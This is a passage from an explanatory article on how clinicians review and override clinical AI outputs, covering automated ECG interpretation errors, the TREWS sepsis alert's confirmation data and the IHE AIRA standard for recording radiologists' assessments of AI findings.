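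The 31.3% figure comes from only part of the 769,088 ECGs the hospital recorded in those years. Chiu and colleagues left out reports that no physician had reviewed. They also excluded physicians with extremely high rates, such as those who changed more than 95% of their reports, which lowers the average. To keep the eight physicians who had read by far the most tracings from dominating the results, they used a random sample of 10,000 from each, so the other physicians count for more than their actual share of the hospital's reports. The hospital's overall rate could therefore be higher or lower than 31.3%, depending on how often those eight make changes.

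### Why a changed report is not a corrected error

Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, so rewording a correct statement for style counted the same as catching a missed heart attack. Nobody re-read the tracings to decide whether the machine or the physician was right. For example, physicians added "sinus rhythm", the term for the heart's normal rhythm, to 1,619 reports and deleted it from 1,245, but the totals don't show how many of these edits were improvements.

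Some were probably mistakes, since experts often disagree about ECGs. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians initially gave the same interpretation of only 71% of tracings. In many of the others, at least one physician had missed a finding or reported one that wasn't there.

Unchanged reports are just as hard to interpret. A physician may leave a report alone because it is correct, because she missed an error or because she barely looked. The fall to 18.4% could mean that the program improved or that physicians checked its readings less.

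A better way to count errors is to have experts read the tracings without seeing the machine's text. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) did this for 526 adults with heart complaints, using a different maker's device. Trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists who had not seen the machine's readings checked the students' work. About 39% of the machine's readings contained an error (46% for patients aged 60 or over and 32% for younger patients). The machine missed abnormalities about as often as it reported false ones, and some readings contained both errors.

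That 39% is the share of reports with at least one error, so it is higher than the error rate for individual statements would be. NewYork-Presbyterian describes an earlier study at Weill Cornell in which only 7.8% of the computer's rhythm statements needed revision after researchers excluded patients with pacemakers.

### False atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is a useful label for studying overrides because a wrong label can lead directly to treatment. The irregular rhythm raises the risk of stroke, so many patients with it take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Doctors make the same decision about anticoagulants for atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

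Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied ECGs from all 31 primary care centres in Kronoberg, a region of southern Sweden. In the first half of 2016, the ECG program labelled 988 adults as having atrial fibrillation or flutter. Experts re-read the tracings and found 89 of the labels (9%) to be wrong. Flutter labels were wrong much more often (27 of 80) than fibrillation labels (62 of 908). Extra heartbeats, which make a normal rhythm look irregular, caused about half of the errors.

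The primary care physician's interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89 patients. The physician had accepted the wrong label in 36 cases (47%) and corrected it in 41 (53%). Twelve patients were wrongly started on anticoagulants. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in these patients' records, and five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis. Ten patients went to an emergency department because of a wrong label.

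In nine cases, the primary care physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the label every time. If these nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians caught only 32 of the other 68 errors on their own. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the false labels were hard to detect, so some physicians might well have made the same mistake without the machine, but the study had no comparison group for estimating how many.

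The study also didn't measure how often physicians rejected correct labels. There were 899 correct labels, so wrongly rejecting 41 of them (4.6%) would have cancelled out the 41 corrections. Counting errors may be the wrong standard, though, because a patient whose real fibrillation goes untreated may have a stroke. Every tracing carried one of the two labels, so the study can't show how often physicians noticed fibrillation that the machine had missed.

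Hospital studies have found higher correction rates:

- Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, identified 382 patients whom the computer had wrongly labelled as having atrial fibrillation. The physicians who ordered the ECGs failed to correct the label for 92 of them (24%), so the correction rate was 76%. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, and 43 ended up with a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the machine's mistake.
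- Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, found 217 tracings on which the computer had either reported a false fibrillation or missed a real one. Only 17 errors (7.8%) went uncorrected, which gives a correction rate of 92%. Lindow and colleagues put the rate in this study at 85%.

Lindow and colleagues think that primary care physicians correct fewer errors because they are less skilled at reading ECGs. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in which errors they include. Bae and colleagues included errors that the machine corrected when staff repeated the ECG, and those corrections don't reflect the physician's skill. Smith, who co-wrote a 2019 study of a neural network for reading ECGs, quotes a result closer to the Swedish one. When a conventional program was wrong about atrial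 fibrillation, the reading after a physician's review was correct only 62% of the time.

### When the machine's reading helps

These studies of atrial fibrillation all look at cases where the machine was wrong. Finding out whether its readings help physicians overall also requires counting the cases where it was right. Tsai and colleagues did this in a randomised trial, which Lindow and colleagues summarise. Internal medicine residents interpreted two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the machine's readings only for the first set, and the other group only for the second. Two cardiologists decided whether each machine reading was correct. The table shows how often the residents were right.

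| | Without the machine's reading | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 53% | 68% |
| Machine wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct reading raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 9. Whether the readings help overall depends on how often the machine is right. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, the residents' accuracy is

with the reading: 0.68·*a* + 0.48·(1 − *a*)

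without it: 0.53·*a* + 0.57·(1 − *a*)

The reading helps when the upper expression is larger, that is, when

0.15·*a* > 0.09·(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* > 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. On these figures, residents are better off with the machine's reading as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. The machine that Kraik and colleagues tested clears this bar, with about 61% of whole reports correct, and so does the Swedish program, with 91% of its fibrillation and flutter labels correct.

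Although the threshold is low, the residents' check can still make the machine's answers worse. With the machine's reading, their accuracy simplifies to 0.48 + 0.20·*a*, which is higher than the machine's own accuracy only if *a* is below 0.60. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the residents would score about 53% without its readings and 66% with them, while the machine alone would score 90%. Most of the residents' errors with the readings would come from rejecting correct ones.

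The calculation treats the four percentages as fixed, but physicians would probably defer more to a machine they knew to be very accurate, which would increase both the gain from correct readings and the loss from wrong ones. The percentages are also estimates. If the true loss from a wrong reading were 18 points rather than 9, the threshold would be about 55%.

Another assumption is that the machine's errors in practice are like those in the trial. In the trial, residents working alone did slightly better on the tracings that the machine got wrong (57%) than on those it got right (53%), so its errors were not especially hard for people to avoid. Physicians may catch fewer errors when the tracing is also hard for people. In an experiment with simulated cases by Hillson and colleagues, also summarised by Lindow and colleagues, machine readings made primary care physicians more accurate and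 25% faster. But two of the tracings carried a wrong rhythm label, which only 24% of the physicians corrected on one tracing and 10% on the other.

Finally, the calculation gives every error the same weight. If the machine is right 90% of the time, its readings would prevent 13.5 errors per 100 tracings and cause 0.9. The errors it causes would have to be more than 15 times as harmful as those it prevents for residents to be better off without it. That could be true of a missed heart attack compared with a misnamed extra beat, but it is unlikely for ECGs in general.

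### Newer AI readers

Conventional programs such as 12SL mainly apply rules that people wrote. Newer ones use deep learning to learn patterns from large collections of recorded ECGs. The neural network in Smith's study diagnosed atrial fibrillation better than a conventional program did, even after a physician had reviewed the program's readings. Chiu and colleagues' 2025 review of the newer systems cites evidence that AI-written reports need fewer major edits than 12SL's and are closer to physicians' final versions.

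Fewer edits save physicians time but, like the edits at Cedars-Sinai, they are imperfect evidence of accuracy. If physicians start from the AI's text, the final version will resemble it partly because they deferred to it.

Physicians can't check some of the new classifications by overreading the tracing. Chiu and colleagues list several conditions that deep-learning systems can infer from an ECG, including high blood potassium, blocked coronary arteries, and atrial fibrillation in a patient whose heart is beating normally during the recording. A physician can recognize fibrillation by the missing waves on an ordinary tracing, but she can't see a past or future episode in a normal one. To check such a label, she would need a blood test, a scan of the arteries or a longer recording. If she signs before the result arrives, she is confirming a label that she can't judge from the tracing.

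## The TREWS sepsis alert: a page for confirming or dismissing

Clinicians using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, are supposed to confirm that a patient has sepsis before treatment begins, whereas cardiologists often sign an electrocardiogram after treatment has begun. Once clinicians confirm sepsis in TREWS, they can order treatment from the same page.

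In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* notes that symptoms of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other conditions. In the United States, sepsis affects about 1.7 million people a year and kills up to 270,000 of them, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, and mortality rises by about 8% for each hour treatment is delayed. Staff take blood cultures, measure lactate (a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues) and give antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Under US quality rules, they should do much of this within three hours. Treating everyone who might have sepsis isn't a good solution, because large volumes of fluid can harm patients with heart or kidney failure.

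### From the patient's record to an alert

TREWS uses laboratory results, vital signs, clinicians' notes, past procedures, medical history and medicines, but not antibiotics. An antibiotic order often means that someone already suspects an infection, so leaving it out probably makes the program less likely to repeat what clinicians already think, though their notes can still reveal a suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this problem in a rival product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when researchers restricted it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

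The developers trained the program on five years of records from three hospitals. It calculates a risk score from each patient's data and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. At each new hospital, the developers set the threshold so that the program would have caught 80% of past sepsis cases there.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians at the first hospital to use TREWS wanted alerts they could verify at the bedside, so the program also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them. Waiting gives up some of the warning time that a prediction could offer.

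The alert is an icon in the clinician's list of patients. It doesn't interrupt other work, and nobody has to respond. The hospital's previous sepsis alert was a pop-up based on fixed rules. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder a lactate test, even after they had indicated the patient did not have sepsis.

### What the clinician can enter

Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart with three sections:

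- In the nursing section, a nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on if the patient shows signs of a new or worsening infection or a changed mental state.
- In the evaluation section, a provider (a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner) can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available.
- The treatment section shows which steps staff have completed. Only providers can place orders there.

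The page also gives estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and lists the measurements behind the alert with stars beside the most important ones. To choose which to star, the program replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. It stars the measurements whose replacement changes the risk most.

The question on the page is whether the patient has sepsis now, but a provider may also think about what confirming will lead to. She might believe a patient with heart failure has sepsis but still dismiss the alert to avoid starting the fluids that standard treatment requires. The developers considered this possibility and found no significant link between dismissal and chronic heart, kidney or lung disease.

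A dismissal records the provider's opinion at that moment, and she can still treat the patient for sepsis later. Providers can also treat a patient for sepsis without entering anything on the page.

### Who responded to the alerts

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of use at five hospitals, ending in March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised an alert in 31,591 of them, about one in 15. It flagged 82% of the 9,805 visits that the researchers later classified as sepsis.

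Providers evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. This is a high response rate. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report that clinicians respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from most systems, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a hospital system whose staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

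Alert burden probably explains part of the difference. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that an outside test of a widely used commercial sepsis model found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For TREWS, the positive predictive value works out to about 25%, since 8,033 of the 31,591 flagged visits met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The program raised no alert for about 95% of patients without sepsis, but only about 2% of all patients had sepsis, so three in four alerts were still false by those criteria.

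Among patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics, emergency department staff were 22% more likely than other providers to evaluate an alert within three hours. Providers who had evaluated another alert in the previous 30 days were also more likely to do so than those who hadn't. Prompt evaluation was more common for patients over 70 and during the day shift, and less common in units that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This last finding fits the idea that providers have less attention for each alert when there are many, even if the alerts don't interrupt them.

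Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals in 2018 and 2019. All 20 preferred TREWS to the old pop-up. Most could not say how its logic differed from fixed rules, and they did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision. They had learned to trust it by watching how it behaved, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about its validation. Time pressure limited how much they used the starred measurements.

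This differs from the Emory survey, in which every clinician rated transparency as important. The Emory clinicians were mostly describing what they would want from AI, while these 20 had used one system for at least six months. However, the 20 worked at a hospital where the system had been well received, and some of the system's developers co-wrote the study.

The physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS. An emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Several interviewees still worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one said they had already seen this happen.

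### Why a dismissal is hard to score

Sepsis has no perfect reference test, so researchers can't look up whether a clinician was right to dismiss an alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues instead applied a set of rules to the records afterward. They counted a visit as sepsis if symptoms and orders suggested an infection and the patient developed related organ dysfunction within 48 hours, allowing for chronic illnesses that can look similar.

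The table compares those labels with what providers entered. Three of the four figures come from subtracting the paper's counts from one another.

| | Provider confirmed | Provider dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, according to the rules | 5,388 | 2,233 |
| No sepsis, according to the rules | 5,256 | 15,366 |

On these figures, the providers made far fewer errors than they would have by confirming every alert. They rightly dismissed almost seven alerts for each one they wrongly dismissed. But treating the two kinds of error as equally harmful is hard to defend here. If missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, treating every flagged patient would have been better than following the providers' answers. Dismissals probably did less harm than this comparison suggests, because providers could change their minds.

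The figures in the table are also less certain than they look. About half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis according to the rules. Some were probably false alarms that providers accepted, and others real cases that the rules missed. Henry, Adams and colleagues say they could not measure whether the alerts led to too many antibiotic prescriptions. That measurement would have helped show how much harm the false confirmations did.

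Timing can also make a correct dismissal look like a mistake. If a provider dismisses an alert at noon and the patient develops sepsis that evening, the visit would count as sepsis, even though the provider may have been right at noon.

The rules also depend partly on what clinicians do. A provider who suspects sepsis orders tests and treatment, which help the visit qualify as a sepsis case. If she wrongly dismisses the alert and orders nothing, the patient may never be counted as having sepsis, so the table could make providers look more accurate than they were.

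To study wrong dismissals, the researchers included only patients with sepsis who had received no antibiotics before the alert but then received them for at least four days, or until death or transfer. This stricter definition makes it more likely that the patients really had an infection, but it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Providers evaluated alerts for 2,463 such patients within three hours and dismissed the alerts for 712 of them (29%).

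Dismissals in this group were more common when the patient lacked the usual signs of sepsis, was younger or was more severely ill overall. They were also more common in the evening and at night. An alert is potentially most useful when sepsis is hard to recognise, which is also when a provider has least reason to believe it. Henry, Adams and colleagues suggest that busy staff may also find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the evaluation and its paperwork.

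### Prompt confirmation and survival

In a companion study, Adams and colleagues (2022) examined deaths. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours with all the others, whose alerts providers dismissed, left unanswered or confirmed later. They adjusted for differences in how the patients presented and how ill they were.

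After adjustment, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) in the promptly confirmed group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. These figures imply mortality of about 17.6% without prompt confirmation and 14.3% with it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed.

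Earlier treatment could plausibly explain the reported reduction in mortality. In the study by Henry, Adams and colleagues, the adjusted median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. If each hour of delay really raises mortality by 8%, saving 1.85 hours would lower it by about 13%, which is most of the reported reduction.

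But nobody randomly assigned providers to confirm alerts, and *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Providers might confirm straightforward cases quickly, and those patients might be more likely to survive anyway. Suppose confirmation has no effect on survival, and 10% of patients with straightforward cases die, compared with 25% of those with confusing ones. If 71% of the promptly confirmed patients were straightforward cases, compared with 49% of the others, mortality would still differ by the full 3.3 points. That would be a large imbalance to remain after adjustment, but a smaller one could still account for part of the difference.

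Staffing could have a similar effect. A team with time to open the page promptly may also have time to take cultures, give fluids and notice when a patient gets worse. Adjusting for the patient's condition doesn't remove differences in how busy the staff were.

Henry, Adams and colleagues partly answer the first objection. Of the patient characteristics they tested, only age predicted whether a provider would evaluate an alert within three hours, so providers were apparently not responding only to obvious cases. They argue that using the tool as intended can lead to faster treatment and better outcomes. However, the mortality study grouped patients by whether a provider confirmed the alert, and patient characteristics did predict whether providers confirmed or dismissed alerts.

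I think the comparison group is a bigger problem than either of these objections.

The comparison group included every patient whose provider failed to recognise sepsis within three hours, and patients would probably do worse after a missed diagnosis whether or not the hospital had an alert. A physician who already suspected sepsis might order antibiotics and click "confirm" as a formality. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that patients do better when someone recognises sepsis promptly, but much weaker evidence that TREWS caused the recognition. Researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the alert to measure its effect.

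Some later accounts drop this distinction. Scientific American credited the algorithm with "cutting the condition's hospital mortality rate by 18 percent". Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group that uses Bayesian Health's commercial sepsis system, said in a press release (2025) that the model's performance and high adoption "led to" the reduction.

The developers also have a financial interest in the result. Suchi Saria, one of the lead researchers, founded Bayesian Health and holds equity in it. Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to a share of revenue under a licence agreement with the company, and the university also owns equity. The developers declared these interests, which make independent trials more valuable but don't invalidate the findings.

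### Randomised trials and newer versions

Trials of other sepsis alerts suggest that alerts can speed up treatment, though perhaps by less than the TREWS comparison implies. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two:

- In a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, one group had an early warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist.
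- In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, probably because staff there already treated most patients quickly.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that having a sepsis alert system was associated with a 19% lower risk of death. The TREWS figure is similar, but it concerns whether a provider confirmed the alert. Hospitals often introduce alerts along with training and other improvements, so some of the benefit seen in simple before-and-after comparisons may come from those changes rather than the software.

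There is still little evidence about patients for machine-learning alerts in particular. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, measured what happened in actual care, and one of those was the TREWS study.

The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's current product on April 30, 2026. It uses 115 items from the patient's record and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". According to the FDA's clearance summary (2026), the product was tested on 7,732 hospital visits. A computer screened out some records as clearly free of sepsis, and physicians reviewed all the others. The test therefore did not rely on the treating provider's click as the correct answer, although the reviewers still had to judge from what that provider had recorded.

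The device flagged 185 of 233 visits with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of sepsis onset. The company's preset target required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%, but it was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device on the basis of its overall performance. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, partly because a patient could receive several and a flag outside the 24-hour window counted as false. Counting each visit once, a provider who confirmed every flag would be right in about 19% of flagged visits.

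Cleveland Clinic had installed Bayesian's system at 13 hospitals by September 2025. The clinic, which has invested in Bayesian, reports that one pilot hospital had a tenfold drop in false alerts and identified 46% more cases than with older rule-based tools. These figures compare the alerts, and neither the clinic's announcement nor the FDA summary gives the share of flags that providers confirmed or dismissed.

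## The AIRA standard: how accepted and rejected findings are stored

A hospital can measure how often its clinicians confirm or override an AI only if it stores each decision. Some record systems make this hard. At the HealthPartners clinics, for example, the final ECG report overwrites the unconfirmed one in the patient's chart. Radiology now has a proposed standard for storing the AI's original findings and the radiologist's decision about each one.

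Hospitals keep scans in a central image archive, where radiologists and other doctors can open them. Scanners and archives use a shared format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which packages an image with details such as the patient's name and the date. Each package, or *object*, has its own identifying number. An object can also hold a list of measurements, the outline of a tumour or a screenshot, so an AI program can store its findings in the archive beside the scan.

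*AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) sets out how software should store a reviewer's decisions about AI findings. Its publisher, Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), is a standards body that writes rules for using existing formats so that products from different makers work together. IHE released the current version of AIRA for trial use in June 2025. The standard is meant to show other doctors only the findings that a reviewer has confirmed, and to collect data on how well the AI performs.

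### Six statuses

Under AIRA, each finding gets one of six statuses:

- **Accepted:** the reviewer considers the finding correct.
- **Modified:** the reviewer has changed the finding to make it correct.
- **Added:** the AI missed the finding and the reviewer has supplied it.
- **Rejected:** the reviewer considers the finding incorrect.
- **Unable to assess:** the reviewer looked but still can't tell whether the finding is correct.
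- **Unassessed:** nobody has assessed the finding.

Accepted, modified and added findings count as *confirmed*, and the other three kinds as *unconfirmed*. If a radiologist overrides the AI's measurement of a nodule (a small round spot in the lung), the nodule still counts as confirmed. So does a nodule that the radiologist adds because the AI did not report it. The share of confirmed findings is therefore a poor measure of how often radiologists agree with the AI.

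Confirmed findings get a second label. "Clinically relevant" means, for example, that the radiologist used the finding in her report. "Relevant for Q/A analysis" means that the finding is correct but matters only for checking the AI's quality. This label might apply to a tiny scar that the AI described accurately.

### One scan with four nodules

Suppose an AI program marks three nodules on a chest CT scan and stores them in one object. The radiologist agrees with the first, re-measures the second and decides the third is a blood vessel. She also finds a nodule the program missed. The sizes in the table are invented, but the four decisions match an example in the standard.

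| Nodule | AI's original result | Replacement result | Status in the assessment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 mm | 6 mm | Accepted |
| B | 9 mm | 7 mm | Modified |
| C | 5 mm | Absent | Rejected |
| D | Absent | 8 mm | Added |

When she finishes, her software creates three new objects:

1. The *replacement result* contains nodules A, B and D. It carries a "verified" flag and the radiologist's name, and it links back to the AI's original.
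2. The *assessment record* lists all four nodules with their statuses. Its entries for A, B and D point to the replacement, while its entry for C points to the AI's original, the only place where C still exists.
3. The *rejection note* tells the archive to hide the AI's original object. This hides the whole object, including the original versions of A and B.

The rejection note's title, "Rejected for Quality Reasons", can be misleading. If the radiologist had accepted all three of the AI's nodules and added none, her software would still have created a replacement to set the "verified" flag and issued a rejection note for the original. A hospital that counted rejection notes instead of the statuses in the assessment record could conclude that an AI was always wrong when radiologists had agreed with everything it reported.

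The replacement result can also mislead someone who reads it on its own, because the software copies the AI maker's name into it even though a person found nodule D. Only the assessment record shows which nodules the AI found.

This depends on the AI giving each finding its own identifying number. Some programs store findings as a screenshot or a PDF instead, so the radiologist has to judge the whole picture at once. If the three findings were in a screenshot, accepting it would leave the blood vessel marked as a nodule, and rejecting it would hide two real nodules. She could avoid both problems only if her software could produce a corrected picture.

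### Who can see the rejected nodule

A surgeon who opens the scan later sees nodules A, B and D by default, which should match the written report. The archive hides the AI's original results from ordinary searches, so the surgeon won't see C marked as a nodule or B labelled as 9 mm.

However, the archive keeps the original and makes hidden objects available at a second network address. Three kinds of software can use this address: software for assessing findings, software for analysing the AI's performance, and ordinary viewing software that the hospital has set up to do so. The hospital can limit access to particular users, such as staff who investigate errors.

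Hiding rejected findings protects patients when the radiologist is right, since nobody will order a biopsy of a blood vessel because of an old AI mark. But if the radiologist was wrong and C was an early cancer, whoever reads next year's scan won't see by default that an AI once marked the spot. They will still have the old images, but nothing will draw their attention to that part of them. It would make sense to let radiologists who compare scans over time see rejected findings, perhaps after they have finished their own reading.

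A radiologist writing a report doesn't have to give every AI finding a status. By default, the replacement also leaves out findings that are unassessed or that she was unable to assess, though a hospital can change this setting. The standard is inconsistent here, because another passage has software remove only rejected and modified findings. Two products could follow different passages and show doctors different findings for the same scan.

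IHE leaves hospitals to decide who may see AI findings before a radiologist has assessed them. A hospital can restrict these findings to the department that took the images, but an emergency doctor might need them sooner. Hospitals face the same choice with "unconfirmed" ECGs.

### The verifying observer

The person named on the replacement result is its *verifying observer*. The object also records that person's organisation and the time. The assessment record can list several participants, but one person must be responsible for the outcome.

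Suppose a second radiologist looks at the scan the next day and changes nodule B from 7 mm to 8 mm. Her software creates another replacement and hides the first one. She is now the verifying observer for A and D as well, although she may not have looked at either of them.

IHE reasons that the verifying observer is responsible for every finding in the new object, whoever assessed it before. Its committee asked whether this was acceptable and answered "Yes, maybe not today but in the future", once AI systems are more mature and the law accepts it. The rule is therefore a design assumption, and courts may assign responsibility differently.

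This gives anyone with a question about the current findings one person to contact. But the second radiologist must either recheck two nodules she had no reason to doubt or sign for work she hasn't done. Some radiologists might decide that a one-millimetre correction isn't worth it. The first radiologist's name is still in the hidden version, which the new object links to, but someone has to follow the links to find it.

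The standard also has no rule for conflicts between reviewers who work at the same time. If one radiologist accepts nodule C while another rejects it, the hospital or its software supplier has to decide which result to show.

A program can also assess findings, for instance by comparing them with the radiologist's report. The object in this example is a structured report, which DICOM currently allows only a human to verify, so a replacement made by a program carries the flag "unverified". A doctor who sees that flag might assume that the findings haven't been checked, even though a program has checked them.

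### What the record leaves out

When a physician rejects an AI finding, AIRA does not record how serious the error was. A harmless scar mistaken for a nodule gets the same status as a blood vessel mistaken for a large tumour, so statistics on rejections can't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones. IHE lists whether to record severity as an open question. It expects that severity might interest product developers, regulators and hospital quality staff, but would not be particularly useful to the physicians reading the images. Leaving it out also saves those physicians the work of entering it.

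The record also has no field for why a finding was rejected, or for whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's findings. It does have a field for the basis of the assessment, which can be an automated comparison with one person's report, a review by one person or a review by several people.

IHE doesn't define how to assess a finding or what makes it clinically relevant. Radiologists at one hospital might reject a nodule that is real but too small to matter, while those at another might accept it and label it relevant only for quality analysis. The first hospital would report a higher rejection rate for the same program. Hospitals can also record statuses at different levels of detail. For nodule B, one might mark the whole finding as modified, while another might accept the nodule and mark only its diameter as modified.

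The omission is understandable, because a single set of criteria for every kind of AI would be hard to write, but it means that hospitals need to agree on criteria before they compare rates. IHE warns that, without additional processes, the assessments are of limited use for retraining AI models.

### What the records can measure

Suppose an AI reports 100 nodules in a month, and radiologists accept 90 and reject 10. The agreement rate is

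90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

This is also the AI's positive predictive value if the radiologists are right every time. If they make mistakes, the two figures can differ:

| | Radiologist accepts | Radiologist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Real nodule (80) | 78 | 2 |
| False nodule (20) | 12 | 8 |

The radiologists still accept 90 findings and reject 10, so the agreement rate is still 90%. But only 80 of the 100 findings are real nodules, so the positive predictive value is 80%. The two figures match only if the radiologists wrongly accept as many findings as they wrongly reject, which includes the case where they make no mistakes.

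Reviewers who defer to the AI make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose that, roughly as in the Swedish study of ECGs, 9% of an AI's labels are wrong and physicians correct about half of those. If they never reject a correct label, the agreement rate will be about 95%, although only 91% of the labels are right.

How a hospital handles missing decisions can have the same effect. For performance monitoring, IHE proposes that reviewers document all incorrect findings and that software regard the rest as accepted. This saves a lot of clicking, but it also counts findings that a radiologist never looked at as accepted. Using only the findings that radiologists put in their reports would avoid this problem but would leave out correct findings that were too minor to mention.

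A second reading of a sample can correct the estimate. Suppose other radiologists, who don't know the first decisions, re-read 45 of the 90 accepted nodules and all 10 rejected ones. They find that 6 of the 45 are false and 2 of the 10 are real. At that rate, about 12 of the 90 accepted nodules are false, so the estimated number of real nodules is 90 − 12 + 2 = 80, the true figure in the table. The estimate would be less exact in practice, since samples vary and the second readers can be wrong too.

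#### Problems with the published formula

IHE's own formula for the "prevalence of correct results" doesn't give 90% for these 100 nodules. It divides accepted findings by the sum of accepted and modified ones, which leaves out the rejected findings altogether:

90 / (90 + 0) = 100%

The companion formula for incorrect results divides the sum of rejected, modified and added findings by the same total, which gives 10/90, or about 11%. The "correct" and "incorrect" results then add up to 111%, which looks like a drafting error. Until someone fixes it, hospitals would do better to divide by the number of findings the AI reported.

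Modified findings need separate treatment. Suppose the radiologists had corrected the AI's measurements of 15 of the 90 nodules that they didn't reject. The AI would have been right that all 90 nodules were present but right in every detail about only 75. The 90% figure matters more if doctors use the program to find nodules, and the 75% figure if they use it to track growth. The standard counts modified findings as incorrect in the formulas above but as true positives when calculating positive predictive value.

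#### Missed disease

None of these figures shows how many nodules the AI missed. Estimating its sensitivity requires the added findings.

If the 90 accepted nodules are all real, the 10 rejected ones are all false, and the radiologists add 10 nodules that the AI missed, then the AI found 90 of the 100 known real nodules. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 90%. If both the AI and the radiologists missed another 20 nodules, the true sensitivity is 90/120, or 75%.

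To make even the first estimate, radiologists have to add missed nodules to the AI's results as well as mention them in the report. This includes scans where the AI found nothing, when radiologists are probably most likely to forget. If they add none, the sensitivity calculated from the record will be 100%. Follow-up scans and biopsies can reveal some of the disease that everyone missed, but those findings are outside the assessment record.

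#### Changes over time

Override records are probably more useful for detecting changes in an AI's behaviour than for measuring how good it is. If radiologists make mistakes at a steady rate, a sudden rise in rejections still suggests a problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists override rates among the things to track after a hospital starts using a system. According to the review, an AI's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because the patients, the devices or clinical practice have changed.

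Some month-to-month variation in the number of rejected findings is due to chance. If radiologists normally reject 10% of findings and the AI reports 100 a month, they reject 10 a month on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. About 4 to 16 rejections in a month would be unremarkable, but 20 would be worth investigating.

A rise in the rate needs to be investigated because it can have several causes. IHE lists poor image quality, use of the AI outside its intended purpose, changes in the data, and gaps in training or in how the hospital has connected the system. A new radiologist with stricter habits could also raise the rate. A fall is just as ambiguous, as it was for the ECG reports at Cedars-Sinai.

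### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry takes a different approach. According to *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024), it collects the AI's results, the text of the radiologist's report and technical details of the scan. It accepts only final reports. For example, a program that looks for a collapsed lung might report a large collapse on the right side. If the final report describes a small collapse on the right, then according to the radiologist, the AI was right about the presence and side of the collapse but wrong about its size.

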